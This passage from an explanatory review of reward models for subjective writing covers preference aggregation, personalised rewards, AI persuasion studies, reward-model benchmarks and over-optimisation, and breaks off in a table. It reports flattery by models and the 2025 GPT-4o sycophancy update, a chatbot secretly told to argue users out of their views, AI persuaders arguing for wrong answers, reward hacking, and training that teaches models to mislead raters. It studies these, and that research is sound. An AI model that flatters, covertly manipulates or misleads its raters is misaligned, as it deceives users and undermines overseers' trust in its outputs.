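A simpler remedy keeps single scores but makes the gap between them depend on how far raters agree. Padmakumar and colleagues add a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss:

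margin = |votes for the first response − n ÷ 2| ÷ (n ÷ 2)

loss = −ln σ(s_chosen − s_rejected − margin)

With ten votes, a unanimous choice has a margin of 1, a 7 to 3 split has 0.4 and an even split has 0. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when more voters agree.

Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model to generate ten votes per pair, to avoid paying people for them. They compared the reward model's predictions with three annotators' estimates of how ten people would split. On prompts with several good answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626. It made almost no difference on prompts with one correct answer, and on one of the six datasets the correlation fell from 0.677 to 0.637. The test had only 150 pairs, so these changes could easily be noise.

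Simulated votes may also understate disagreement, because language models' values vary much less than people's. Even real votes would not solve the first example, because a 60 to 40 split has a margin of 0.2 and ending A still wins.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to decide openly whom the reward should serve. If a trainer knew the true benefits of the two story endings, different aims would lead to very different policies:

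| Aim | What the policy writes | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the vote | A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Highest average benefit | B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | A ten times in eleven, otherwise B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Each group's favourite | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to serve the worst-off group of raters. The trainer chooses how many groups to use and starts a reward model for each. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each training update then improves the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward.

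They first showed that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. With two groups of equal size, it predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. In one test, a policy trained on that unbalanced data beat the original model only 45.1% of the time by the minority's standards. The max-min policy won 60.0% of the time, and it also did slightly better by the majority's standards, at 57.5% against 55.1%. But GPT-4 simulated all the raters and judged the results, and the two groups' preferences were more clearly divided than those of real readers usually are.

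The worst-off group is also hard to identify with this method, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. The trainer cannot tell from choices alone whether one group's average reward is lower than another's, and must again compare benefits between people. The rule can also sacrifice a large benefit for a small one. In the story example, readers who love B lose most of their benefit so that readers who barely care can have A most of the time.

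### Choosing whose judgement counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the system's owner choose the judges. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new item. The owner specifies the make-up of a twelve-person jury, such as six women or three conservatives. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of those averages.

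"Jury Learning" tested a model that predicts how toxic individual annotators would rate online comments, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made the same prediction for everyone. A version that knew only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Sixteen online moderators then designed juries, which on average reversed 13.6% of the standard model's toxicity decisions.

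Nobody trained a language model on these verdicts, but the method could supply a reward. For instance, a publisher could choose a jury of regular crime fiction readers to judge thrillers. The method would need many judgements linked to identifiable raters, along with personal details that could leak. Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that a system's owner could deliberately exclude a relevant group or use the jury to avoid responsibility for a decision. The method makes the choice of judges visible, but it doesn't determine which choice is right.

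### A separate reward for each reader

A chatbot can avoid much of the conflict by writing different texts for different people, although a novelist or a leaflet writer usually can't. In the story example, giving each group its favourite ending produces the highest average benefit, and the trainer doesn't need to compare how strongly people feel.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion results to policies that know which groups a user belongs to. The groups may overlap, and each user makes only one comparison. The paper's method gives every group the best possible worst-case guarantee at once, and does better still for groups whose members share a favourite. On people's ratings of four coffees, the method's distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning that gave everyone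 the same mix.

The method needs more data when the smallest group is rare, and its worst-case guarantee is no better than before when group membership doesn't help predict preferences. That could be a problem for judgements of taste, since age and sex were weak predictors of what people liked in Higashi's art data. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing a story.

Another problem with training on several groups' rewards together is that some groups may give low scores to everything. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) changes GRPO to compare each output's score with the scores the same group has usually given. When a model had to pick a user's next film from four candidates, this raised accuracy from 63.79% to 65.77%. The gain is small, and the method requires the trainer to sort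 users into groups beforehand.

Rewards tailored to individuals need data from each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 labelled pairs per new user in one of its tests, far more than most people would willingly provide. Reward models are also still unreliable at predicting personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability, the best model scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area.

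The main objection to a personal reward is that it could teach a model to flatter each user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models endorsed claims they should have corrected or qualified. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points. This evidence is indirect because the models were not trained on personal rewards.

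In the same study, pooled human choices favoured agreement only weakly. Preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones more often than the reverse, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. But an average can hide people who enjoy being told they are right, and a reward personalised to them would learn that preference.

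A personal reward for persuasiveness may not benefit the reader at all. It reinforces whatever moves that reader, including appeals to their fears, whereas a personal reward for short stories at least gives readers more of what they like. Tailoring messages to individuals has so far made them only slightly more persuasive, so a trainer would be taking this risk for a small gain.

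## How the same text changes value with its setting

A text's value to a reader depends partly on the occasion, but a reward tailored to that reader still treats it as fixed. An appeal for an animal shelter may fail to persuade someone who read a similar one yesterday. The topic, the reader's existing opinion and the medium can matter too. Trainers usually collect scores in one setting, such as an online survey with paid participants, and then use the policy in many others.

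### Smaller effects and changed rankings

A new setting can raise or lower every text's effect by the same amount, which does little harm. It can also help some texts more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. For any text in any setting,

effect = overall average + text's contribution + setting's contribution + interaction

Suppose two appeals raise support for the shelter by these amounts, on a 100-point scale:

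| Appeal | Readers new to the cause | Readers who have just seen another charity's figures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on animals rehomed | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| The story of one abandoned dog | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The average effect falls from 6.5 points among new readers to 2.5 among the others. If that were the only difference, the figures would lead the story by 1 point with both audiences. But the interaction between appeal and audience adds 2 points to that lead with new readers, making it 3, and subtracts 2 with the others, so the story leads by 1. A policy trained only on new readers would therefore learn to use figures even for readers who are more persuaded by the story.

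GRPO only compares drafts with one another, so it is unaffected if a new setting lowers every draft's effect by the same amount. Halving every effect doesn't change the ranking either, although the trainer then needs more readers to detect the smaller differences. Low persuasive effects outside the laboratory would therefore not by themselves make a laboratory reward useless, but the trainer needs to know whether the ranking changes there.

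### No feature wins everywhere

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments on political adverts, which 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns ran through one testing company in 2018 and 2020. About 500,000 people watched either one of 617 adverts or an unrelated public service film, then rated the candidates or said how likely they were to vote for them. The average advert raised support by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 in the presidential race. Adverts commonly did 50% better or worse than the average.

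Research assistants scored each advert on features that academics or campaign staff believe matter, such as anger, new facts, testimonials and pushiness. In 38 of 39 tests, either the direction of a feature's effect or its statistical significance varied between elections. The exception was pushiness, which was associated with larger effects in both 2020 contests, but only on how favourably viewers saw the candidate.

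The count of 38 overstates the inconsistency, because the scoring was noisy and a feature with a small, steady benefit could easily reach significance in one election and miss it in another by chance. But the features did not explain much even within one election. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the main ones together accounted for between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice.

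Individual adverts performed more consistently. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had tested the same policy adverts twice, six months apart, and the better adverts in the first test tended to do better in the second. This consistency is useful to a campaign choosing which advert to broadcast, but less useful for training a model, because the model has to write new texts and can carry over only what the better adverts had in common.

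Language models show a similar pattern. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. Some models received only an instruction to persuade, while others also received an instruction to rely on information, which had been the best of eight strategies in an earlier study. The second experiment found these effects, in percentage points, on the share of people taking the model's side:

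| Model | Told only to persuade | Also told to rely on information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model without the extra instruction and the least persuasive with it. An older GPT model had also done worse with the instruction in the first experiment. Most of the other differences could be chance, since the margins of error are wide. When Chen and colleagues pooled the two instructions, the models ranked much the same on both issues, with Claude first and Grok last. Persuasive ability seems to carry over between topics better than any one technique does between models.

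A text's persuasiveness can also depend on who people think wrote it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants chatted with a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. But *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as written by an AI or a human expert did not change their effect. Beliefs about the author may have mattered only in conversation because people can't argue back at a written message.

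A message's persuasiveness also depends on what the same speaker said earlier. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders. This lead shrank by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders' success rate stayed steady.

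Nearly all the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had seen through one such attempt, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise, but seeing through a human persuader made no difference. This analysis was exploratory, and people who see through one bad argument may be harder to fool in general. Still, the result suggests that a reward measured on first encounters overvalues confident deception. A trainer who kept the same listeners for ten rounds would measure some of the later drop in persuasiveness.

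### The laboratory result

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change in people who have no choice about seeing the message, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. AI now persuades better than human experts under those conditions, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

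All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a £1,000 top prize. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement over the control group |
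|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's lead depended on the length and speed of its messages. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The AI's lead over human persuaders also varied with the audience. It was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, partly because the latter had less room to become more favourable.

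Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive they were. But Chen and colleagues, who rated conversations for their use of sources and numbers, found almost no link with attitude change. Both results are correlations. They may differ because Hackenburg's team counted claims and compared whole groups, while Chen's rated emphasis and compared single conversations. Rewarding dense facts because of Hackenburg's result might therefore not make another model more persuasive.

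The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7p. The setting did not favour the canvassers, who had to type, could not paste in prepared text and were talking to strangers, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do face to face.

In September 2026 the team contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

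### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, a random group used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

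Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the true effect could be zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

Part of the gap is a matter of reach. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, which gives

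average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached.

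That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so reach explains the smaller part of the gap. The covert chatbot also wrote less about basic income, a median of 54 words in a conversation about something else, while the open one wrote 212. Researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert argument might be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the last day, the effect on those reached was about 0.14, though Velez and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data.

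The experiment therefore compared the persuasion that each setting allows, not the same text in two settings. A long, forceful argument does best in a survey, but in an assistant it would annoy people who had asked about something else. Even the restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. When the researchers replayed users' opening messages with the open instructions, a reward model scored the replies lower than the covert replies. A policy trained on surveys would learn a style that its users might not tolerate.

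### Are the effects missing in the world?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. Persuasion is a useful case because it is one of the few open-ended skills whose test results we can compare with real events. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the volunteers give the AI their full attention and probably don't hold their opinions strongly.

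One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by around four points. When OpenAI first reported on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations had gained a real audience.

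The 1.7% reply rate is evidence about reach. If the conversations had moved everyone who replied by 13 points, as in the British experiments, the average effect on all the voters texted would have been 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points, which is too small for a campaign to notice in its results. The reply rate is therefore compatible with both very persuasive conversations and useless ones. The influence operations have the same problem, because a post that nobody reads provides no evidence of how readers would respond.

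Election results are even weaker evidence. Most of the money went on adverts, not conversations. There was also no comparison group of similar voters who had not seen the adverts, so the Republicans could have lost by a larger or smaller margin without them. Polls can also be wrong for other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote.

Tadepalli's argument is stronger as a point about what the experiments leave out. Getting a stranger to reply is part of persuading them, and it depends partly on the wording of the first message. A survey that pays people to read cannot measure how well an opening line gets a reply. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues, which had a control group, also provides evidence of a gap that reach does not explain.

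In a live test on r/ChangeMyView, AI replies earned deltas more often than human ones. But the posters had asked for counter-arguments, so getting them to read the replies was not an obstacle. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts this experiment in AI's favour but gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere. Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional.

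Human campaigning has a similar gap. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an advert's effect in the field is roughly a hundredth of its effect in a survey, and the errata don't change this estimate. Campaigns still use surveys to choose adverts, assuming that every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion. As far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has tested this assumption, because that would require measuring many adverts' effects in the field. They point out that it could fail if one advert works better at first and another's effect lasts longer, but they also cite a review that found laboratory and field results generally corresponded. A trainer who relies on survey scores makes the same assumption, and an error in it matters more because training pushes a policy far towards whatever scores well in the survey.

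### Standards that move

Settings also change over time, partly in response to what writers do. The quiz players who stopped trusting Claude adapted within ten questions. Over years, readers may tire of a device that once seemed fresh, or learn to recognise it as a sales technique. Liu and colleagues used a model to count repeated rhetorical patterns in the quiz conversations and found far more in the AI persuaders' messages than in the human ones. They suggest that readers resist tactics they can spot. Tadepalli mocks accounts that post in a recognisable AI style and doubts that they persuade anyone.

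A single widely used model can make a style less effective by overusing it. Suppose opening a charity appeal with a story adds 5 points to its score when no other appeal does so, and 1 point less for every tenth of appeals that open the same way. A plain opening always adds 2 points. If a trainer collects scores when 5% of appeals open with a story, the story adds 4.5 points, and a reward based on those scores will keep favouring stories however common they become. If the model comes to write nearly every appeal and opens each with a story, that opening will lower the score by about 5 points. A trainer who kept measuring would have seen the story's advantage over a plain opening disappear once stories reached 30% of appeals.

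This example is invented, and there is little direct evidence of how quickly AI styles lose their effect. The creative writing graduates who avoided passages with AI clichés may have been reacting to overuse, or may have disliked such prose anyway. In the advertising archive, features lost their predictive power between 2018 and 2020, but the candidates and the news also changed, so audiences may not have grown tired of those features.

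Games have a milder version of this problem. A chess opening can lose its value once opponents have studied it, but the rules for winning stay the same. AlphaZero could keep up with better opponents by playing against its own latest version. In persuasion and prose, the people who adapt are also the people whose reactions define success, so old scores go out of date and the trainer has to collect new ones.

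Campaigns already face this cost. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing adverts, and they think testing again in each election is the best way to find out which ones work. A campaign needs to compare only a handful of finished adverts, at about $2.50 per viewer, whereas a trainer would have to refresh the scores for a policy that writes millions of texts.

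## Reward models that stand in for human judges

Paying people to read millions of texts is too expensive, so developers usually collect human judgements on thousands of texts and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model then scores everything the policy writes.

### Why people can't score the outputs themselves

A trainer who could afford enough readers would still have to wait for them to score each batch. They can't score the texts in advance because the policy generates each batch after learning from the previous one.

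*Aligning Autoresearch* describes a fairly modest training run, with 256 responses per update and up to 500 updates. The responses were computer programs, which tests could score. If they had been persuasive texts that each took one reader seven minutes to score, scoring would have added 58 hours to the run, even with 256 readers available around the clock. At the same rate, scoring for R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take about seven weeks and need 512 readers around the clock.

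A reward model removes the wait for human ratings but adds another source of error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first is what the trainer wants, such as a correct answer, which careful experts with unlimited time could usually identify. The second is what ordinary raters report when short of time. The third is what a reward model predicts those raters would report, and the policy trains only on this one.

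### A score, or reasons and then a verdict

Most reward models are scalar, meaning they turn a text into a single number. The trainer takes a language model, replaces the part that chooses the next token with one that outputs a score, and fits the model to people's choices between texts with the Bradley-Terry loss. Scoring a text takes one quick pass through the model, but the score comes with no explanation.

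A generative reward model writes an analysis and then gives a verdict, usually on which of two texts is better. Since each pair in the training data has a known winner, the trainer can reward correct verdicts much as DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in mathematics. Writing the analysis makes each judgement slower and more expensive. An AI judge works the same way but is a general-purpose language model with no special training on the judgements it is meant to predict.

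### A test on creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests all three kinds on creative writing. Researchers at ByteDance and M-A-P, an open-source research group, built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and scripts to advertisements and eulogies. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the instructions.

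Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of its three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different. A reward model is right about a pair if it picks the text the annotators preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

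| Kind | Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Scalar | RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Scalar | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Scalar | Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Generative | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Generative | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Generative | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
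| AI judge | Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best of 14 in English | 68.7% | 62.5% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7% across the two languages, and the 14 AI judges averaged 53.9%. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a standard test of spotting errors and unsafe answers. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that ordinary reward models mostly learn to detect mistakes, and that judging style may require reasoning before scoring.

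The evidence that reasoning helps is weak, because the headline figure of 81.8% comes from one model. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and a scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, matched the higher score. The best and worst generative models are the same size and both come from the RM-R1 series, so something other than reasoning must explain the 25-point gap between them. Among the AI judges, models built to reason, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the others. o3 scored 48.1% in English.

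The results table also seems to contain an error. The English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical except in one genre, where the scores are 48.0 and 49.0. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match so closely by chance, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Correcting it would change the average little. Even if one of the two had scored as well as the best scalar model, the mean would rise only to 54.7%. A bigger problem is that AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence of what scalar models could learn from judgements of prose.

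Some of the models' large swings in accuracy between genres may be noise. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poems and Skywork-Gemma scored 81.8%, but nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it contains only 11 pairs.

The agreement filter removes the pairs that people disagree about most. The remaining pairs test whether a model can recognise a preference that trained readers broadly share, and most of the models failed even this test.

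### Training on a learned reward for stories

A reward model can improve a policy even if it is right much less often than a mathematics checker. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a generative reward model for stories that they trained at Alibaba. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations in which professional screenwriters had picked the better one without saying why. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. The team kept about 1,400 pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained a smaller model to imitate Gemini's analyses, which may not reflect the screenwriters' reasons.

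The smaller model was then trained with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on new pairs where several leading models agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size. Another person might do about as well, since people agreed with one another 59% to 72% of the time in the early preference datasets.

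Comparisons between pairs of stories have to be converted into a reward for each story. For each prompt, Li and colleagues picked one of the policy's drafts at random as a reference and compared every other draft with it, giving +1 to those that beat it and −1 to those that lost. This takes little compute because a group of eight drafts needs only seven comparisons. But if the reference is the best of the eight, the other seven all get −1, so the rewards don't distinguish between them.

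Human annotators then compared the trained model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model over its own starting point 72.4% of the time, with 10.1% ties, and over Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time, with 15.5% ties. In a separate comparison, the trained model won 62.7% of the time against a model trained in the same way with the scalar reward. The scalar reward model was a weak baseline, since its accuracy was barely above chance. It was also trained without Gemini's written reasons, so the comparison tests the effect of that extra information as well as the format.

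*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports the opposite result for scalar models. The researchers trained models to comment on people's stories. The reward was the average of three small scalar models, which they had trained on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback. One predicted whether a comment addressed the story's biggest problem (priority), one whether it was specific to the story, and one whether following it would improve the story (actionability).

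Five people with experience in writing or editing later rated 600 new pieces of feedback. The combined reward correlated at 0.43 with their ratings of how constructive the feedback was, compared with 0.38 for a panel of three much larger AI judges. The gap was wider on actionability (0.42 against 0.23) and almost vanished on priority. The judges were models from 2024, so newer ones might do better. But a small scalar model trained on the right judgements can evidently predict human ratings better than a large general one, and it costs far less to run.

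### Using published prose as the standard

Both of those rewards came from models trained on people's judgements. *Aligning Autoresearch* tries to do without such judgements by treating published writing as the winner of every comparison. In an initial test, AI judges compared sections of good scientific papers with a model's attempts to write the same sections. The judges preferred the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, so a policy trained on their uncorrected verdicts would learn to write less like the experts.

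The team therefore learned the reward. One model wrote scoring criteria for each section, and another revised the instructions for writing them whenever a model's text outscored the expert's. On papers held out from this process, the experts' text went from scoring 4.2 points below the models' to 2.8 points above. The early criteria rewarded attempts to summarise the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded leaving things out. The experts' lead was larger for papers judged well written than for weak ones, which suggests that the criteria measured more than whether a human had written the text.

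A mid-sized model trained on these criteria beat its untrained version by 16 to 2 in blind comparisons of paper sections, and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. These margins are too large to be luck, but the judges were members of the research team who knew what the training was meant to change and may have preferred texts that showed it. They also used their own papers for the first test. A similar attempt with Wikipedia articles raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 10 for the human originals.

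Using published texts also doesn't avoid the question of whose judgement counts. The stories used to develop the criteria were by writers who had won prizes such as the Pulitzer and the Nobel, so the reward reflects the prize juries' taste instead of the raters'.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

If a policy trains on an imperfect reward model for long enough, its score keeps rising while the quality the score stands for starts to fall. This is called over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

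The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have needed an enormous number of human judgements, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labelled pairs of texts, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised against the smaller ones while recording the gold score. They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n drafts and the reward model picks its favourite. The gold score followed these curves:

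best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The distance d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

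With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| Drafts to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The reward model's own score would keep rising down the table, so a trainer who watched only that score would not know when to stop.

Random error explains part of the pattern. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus noise that varies just as much. A text that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than the average text, because high scores are partly luck. But under these assumptions, selecting more strongly for high scores always improves true quality somewhat. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually fell, so the reward models must also have had errors of another kind.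 The most likely kind is a systematic error that the policy can trigger by writing unusual texts, as with the arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing "python".

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, but it didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

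The gold model was consistent and had a single set of tastes, so people's judgements might give messier curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still reports the same shape in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. GPT-4's verdicts stood in for true quality. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) examines how far to train with a given number of comparisons, since the turning point depends on how much data the reward model learned from.

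Stahl and colleagues' story-feedback experiment shows part of this pattern with human raters. Training raised one model's priority reward from 0.67 to 0.93 on one set of stories, and by about 0.16 to 0.17 on the two others. Yet people's ratings of priority, pooled over all three sets, only went from 4.23 to 4.24 out of 5. Higher ratings were possible, since a version trained only on actionability reached 4.45 on priority despite a lower priority reward. Quality didn't fall, but almost none of the apparent gain in priority was real. People's ratings of actionability, on which the reward model agreed better with them, did rise, from 3.70 to 3.96.

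Changing the reward during training can repair some of the damage. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, after one round of training on paper sections, the policy scored 11.0 on its training criteria, compared with 10 for the human originals. On a second set of criteria, written afterwards to catch its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, while the untrained model scored 10.4. Another round of training, which included the second set, brought the policy's score on that set back to 10.4.

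The story version had a fault that its written criteria did not capture. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. Adding a reward from a simple program that compared features such as sentence length with those of the human text brought the average down to 20 without lowering the score on the written criteria.

### Training on approval

A reward model can also fail when it predicts people's reactions accurately, if those reactions are the wrong goal for training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

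OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy.

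The users' clicks were presumably sincere, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have made the same mistake. Pooled human choices in other datasets favour agreement only weakly, but training can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency because it repeatedly rewards the more agreeable draft. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so it is better evidence that user approval can mislead than of the size of the effect.

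### Can training teach a model to mislead its raters?

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, which is harder to notice than flattery. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained small models on three rewards and paid people to judge answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training. The 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and the ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

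| Task and reward | Rise in people's approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
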